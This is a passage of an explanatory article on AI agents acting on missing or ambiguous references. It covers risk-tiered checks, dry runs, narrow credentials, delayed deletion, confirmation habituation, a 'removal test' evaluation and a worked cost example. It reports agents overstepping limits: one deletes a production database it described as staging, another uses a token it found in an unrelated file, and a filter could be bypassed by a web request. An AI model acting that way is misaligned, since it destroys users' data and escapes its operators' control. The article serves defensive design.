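The probe was trained on tasks that supplied the information needed for the right answer, so it learned to detect when a model had used that information badly. This is the bigger uncertainty for missing references, because the results don't show that the probe would detect a missing contract or identify which Alex a user meant. When a model misreads a familiar word in a contract, its internal state might indicate high confidence, as its stated confidence does.

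### Limits at the moment of action

Babu and Indukuri sort actions into four levels of risk, listed in the first column below. The second column lists suggested checks for each level.

| Action | Suggested check |
|---|---|
| Read or search | Show several matches if the name is unclear |
| Draft or prepare | State the assumption in the draft |
| Send, share or update | Have the user confirm the named target, or hold the message briefly |
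| Delete, cancel or close | Do a dry run, ask for confirmation and delay the deletion |

A dry run reports what a command would change without changing it. A good dry run on the PocketOS volume would have reported that the command would delete the production database. The service has to produce this report from its own records, because the agent might wrongly describe the target as staging. The service should also cancel approval of the command if the target changes after the dry run.

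A confirmation should use the same facts. A user can't evaluate "Run volumeDelete on 3d2c42fb?", so the prompt should state what is at stake: "Delete the production database and all its bookings?" For an email, the confirmation should show the recipient's full name, department and address, plus the names of any attachments.

Narrow credentials limit what a mistake can affect. An agent that works on staging can have a token that lets it read and change staging but not reach production or delete volumes. The company also has to keep its other tokens out of files the agent can open, since Crane's agent found its token in an unrelated file. If a service doesn't offer permissions this specific, the company can give the powerful token to a small program that passes on only approved commands from the agent. These limits don't stop an email assistant from writing to the wrong Alex, because it needs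 permission to send email.

Delayed deletion gives people time to notice a mistake, provided it covers requests from programs as well as clicks in a dashboard. The company pays for the extra storage and needs an exception for data it must erase immediately. Delaying an email by a few minutes would similarly let the user cancel it.

Backups help when nobody notices a mistaken deletion in time, but they should be in a separate account that the agent's credentials can't reach. The company still loses any changes made since the last backup, which average 12 hours' worth if backups are daily and the deletion happens at a random time. The company also needs to practise restoring its backups, or it may discover a fault only after losing the original.

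### Why software is more reliable than an instruction

An instruction in the prompt is part of the text the model continues. It makes some outputs less likely, but its effect depends on the rest of the context. For example, Usman's instruction not to infer sentiment often failed once a form required an answer. By contrast, a rule that blocks any deletion in production runs after the model has written the command, so it gives the same result however the model arrived at that command.

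The rule still has to cover the route the agent takes. A filter in the code editor doesn't help if the agent can bypass it with a web request. The agent also must not be able to edit the rule or supply the evidence that satisfies it. The safest place for the rule is usually the service that carries out the action, since every request has to pass through it.

Software can enforce only rules that programmers can define. It can check that a volume belongs to staging, but not whether a vague request for "the usual report" calls for a clarifying question. Instructions to the model are still useful for such judgements, and they also reduce how often it runs into the limits that software enforces.

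### Why people approve without reading

If users see repeated confirmation messages and almost every one is correct, they learn that reading them makes no difference and click through without reading. Psychologists use the term habituation for this weakening response to something repeated.

Clicking through confirmations without reading them can be a sensible use of time. Suppose one confirmation in 500 contains a mistake and each takes ten seconds to read. The user would have to read for about 83 minutes to find one mistake, which is far too long if the mistake would only spoil a draft and waste 12 minutes. But if the confirmation for deleting a database looks the same as the other 499, she will probably click through that one too.

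The most useful remedy is to ask for confirmation only before actions that are hard to reverse. The form can also require a choice, since picking Alex Moreno from a list of three takes more thought than pressing "OK" under a recipient the assistant has already filled in. Some services make users type a database's name before deleting it, which slows them down, although people can copy a name without thinking. A company can test its confirmations with simulated actions by including some wrong ones and counting how many of those its staff approve.

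### The removal test

Developers can measure how a system handles missing references by removing them from requests that normally work:

1. Collect several hundred real requests that the system handled correctly, and remove personal details.
2. Copy each request and remove what it refers to at the point where this could really happen. For an attachment, delete the extracted text but keep the file name. For a contact, add a second person with the same first name and remove the clues that tell them apart.
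3. Keep the originals as a control set.
4. Run both sets several times with the real prompts, forms and tools, but simulate the actions.
5. Count the responses separately for each set.

| Response | Referent removed | Referent intact |
|---|---|---|
| Answers or acts without a flag | Invented answer or silent guess | Normal response, right or wrong |
| States an assumption and proceeds | Flagged guess | Needless caution |
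| Asks a question | Useful if the answer would settle the matter | Needless question |
| Declines | Correct abstention | Needless refusal |
| Returns a form the software can't read | Broken output, even if the model was honest | Broken output |

The control set prevents a system from scoring well by refusing everything. Usman used a similar design for the social media posts, pairing each post without visible replies with a version that had three replies that agreed with each other. A model that always chose "insufficient evidence" would fail half the test. Usman also generates the items from templates, so other researchers can make a fresh set if they suspect a model saw the old one in training.

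Because the developer still has the originals, they can also count how many silent guesses were right. They should count invented contents separately, even when these match the originals, because a summary of a contract the model never received is no more trustworthy when it happens to be correct.

Test prompts should keep users' wording. *PhantomBench* (2026) tested models on concepts that don't exist. The models often answered correctly when asked whether a concept existed, but described it when asked what it meant. They also invented more when asked about a term's origin or uses than about a date or place, perhaps because almost any answer about origin or uses sounds acceptable. When no contract is attached, a test that asks "Did you receive the contract?" would therefore make a system look safer than a test that asks for a summary of it.

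A single overall score can hide the most important result. Babu and Indukuri report safe success, which counts a run as good if the agent acts on the right target or asks when the request is truly ambiguous. By that measure, acting directly scored 74.0% and the gate only 40.0%, because an unnecessary deferral lowers the score as much as an email to the wrong person. When the paper weights wrong targets by their risk, acting directly scores 1.123 and the gate scores zero, the best possible result. A developer needs both measures to decide whether the protection is worth the lost work.

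If a system invents nothing in 300 independent test requests, it could still do so in up to about 1% of requests. That rate may be good enough for drafts, but actions that could do serious damage also need hard limits. The developer should repeat the test after any change to the model, prompt or form, since earlier results may no longer apply.

### A worked example

Suppose an office assistant handles 10,000 requests a day, and 2% of them contain an unresolvable reference. The model acts on half of those 200 requests without flagging its guess, and 70% of these guesses are right. That leaves 30 wrong actions a day, which can range from writing a summary to deleting a file. The next table divides them by cause, using invented numbers.

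| Unresolved reference | Requests | Silent guesses | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Template field with no value | 20 | 10 | 7 | 3 |
| Missing attachment | 60 | 30 | 21 | 9 |
| Definition outside the passage | 40 | 20 | 14 | 6 |
| Name with several matches | 60 | 30 | 21 | 9 |
| Unclear reach of a change or deletion | 20 | 10 | 7 | 3 |
| Total | 200 | 100 | 70 | 30 |

The company now adds checks one at a time. Comparing the lists catches only two thirds of the missing attachments, because software lost 40 of them and users forgot to attach the other 20. Supplying definitions fixes half of the errors caused by missing definitions. One user picks the wrong person from the list of people called Alex.

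| Check added | Wrong actions stopped or undone | Wrong actions left | Daily cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict rendering | 3 | 27 | 20 requests wait until somebody fixes the template |
| Comparing attachment lists | 6 | 21 | 40 users upload a file again, and 10 get a false alarm |
| Sending definitions with passages | 3 | 18 | 500 extra tokens in each of 2,000 requests |
| Choosing among matching names | 8 | 10 | 130 extra questions |
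| Narrow credentials | 1 | 9 | 5 valid requests need a member of staff |
| Dry run and named confirmation | 1 | 8 | 50 confirmations |
| Delayed deletion | 1 | 7 | Two days of extra storage |

The first three checks prevent 12 wrong actions and require little from users beyond some repeated uploads. The questions about names take more of their time. Thirty are about ambiguous requests on which the model would otherwise have guessed, and the other 100 are about clear requests that the software wrongly treats as ambiguous. At a minute each, the questions take about 16 minutes for every mistake they prevent. By the earlier rule for guessing or asking, they are worthwhile only if the average mistake is worse than losing 16 minutes.

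The checks also interrupt some guesses that would have been right, including 7 about template fields, 14 about attachments and 21 about names. Most of the affected requests still succeed, but only after the user answers a question or somebody fixes the problem.

Counting mistakes understates the value of the last three checks. If a wrong change or deletion takes up 1,000 minutes and every other mistake takes up 12, the original 30 mistakes take up 3,324 minutes a day. The first four checks remove 20 mistakes but save only 7% of that time, while the last three remove three mistakes and save 90%. A company worried mainly about serious damage should therefore start with credentials, deletion and backups, even though these checks come last in the path of a request.

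Asking users to confirm every action would be a poor substitute. At ten seconds each, 10,000 confirmations a day would take users almost 28 hours in total, and only about one in 333 of those actions would contain a mistake.

The company can replace these invented figures with its own. Logs of failed templates, missing attachments and searches with several matches would give a rough estimate of the 2%, and the removal test would measure how often the model guesses silently and how often those guesses are right. If 90% of the guesses about names were right, the same 130 questions would take nearly 50 minutes for each mistake they prevented, and the company would probably want to ask only about emails sent outside the company.
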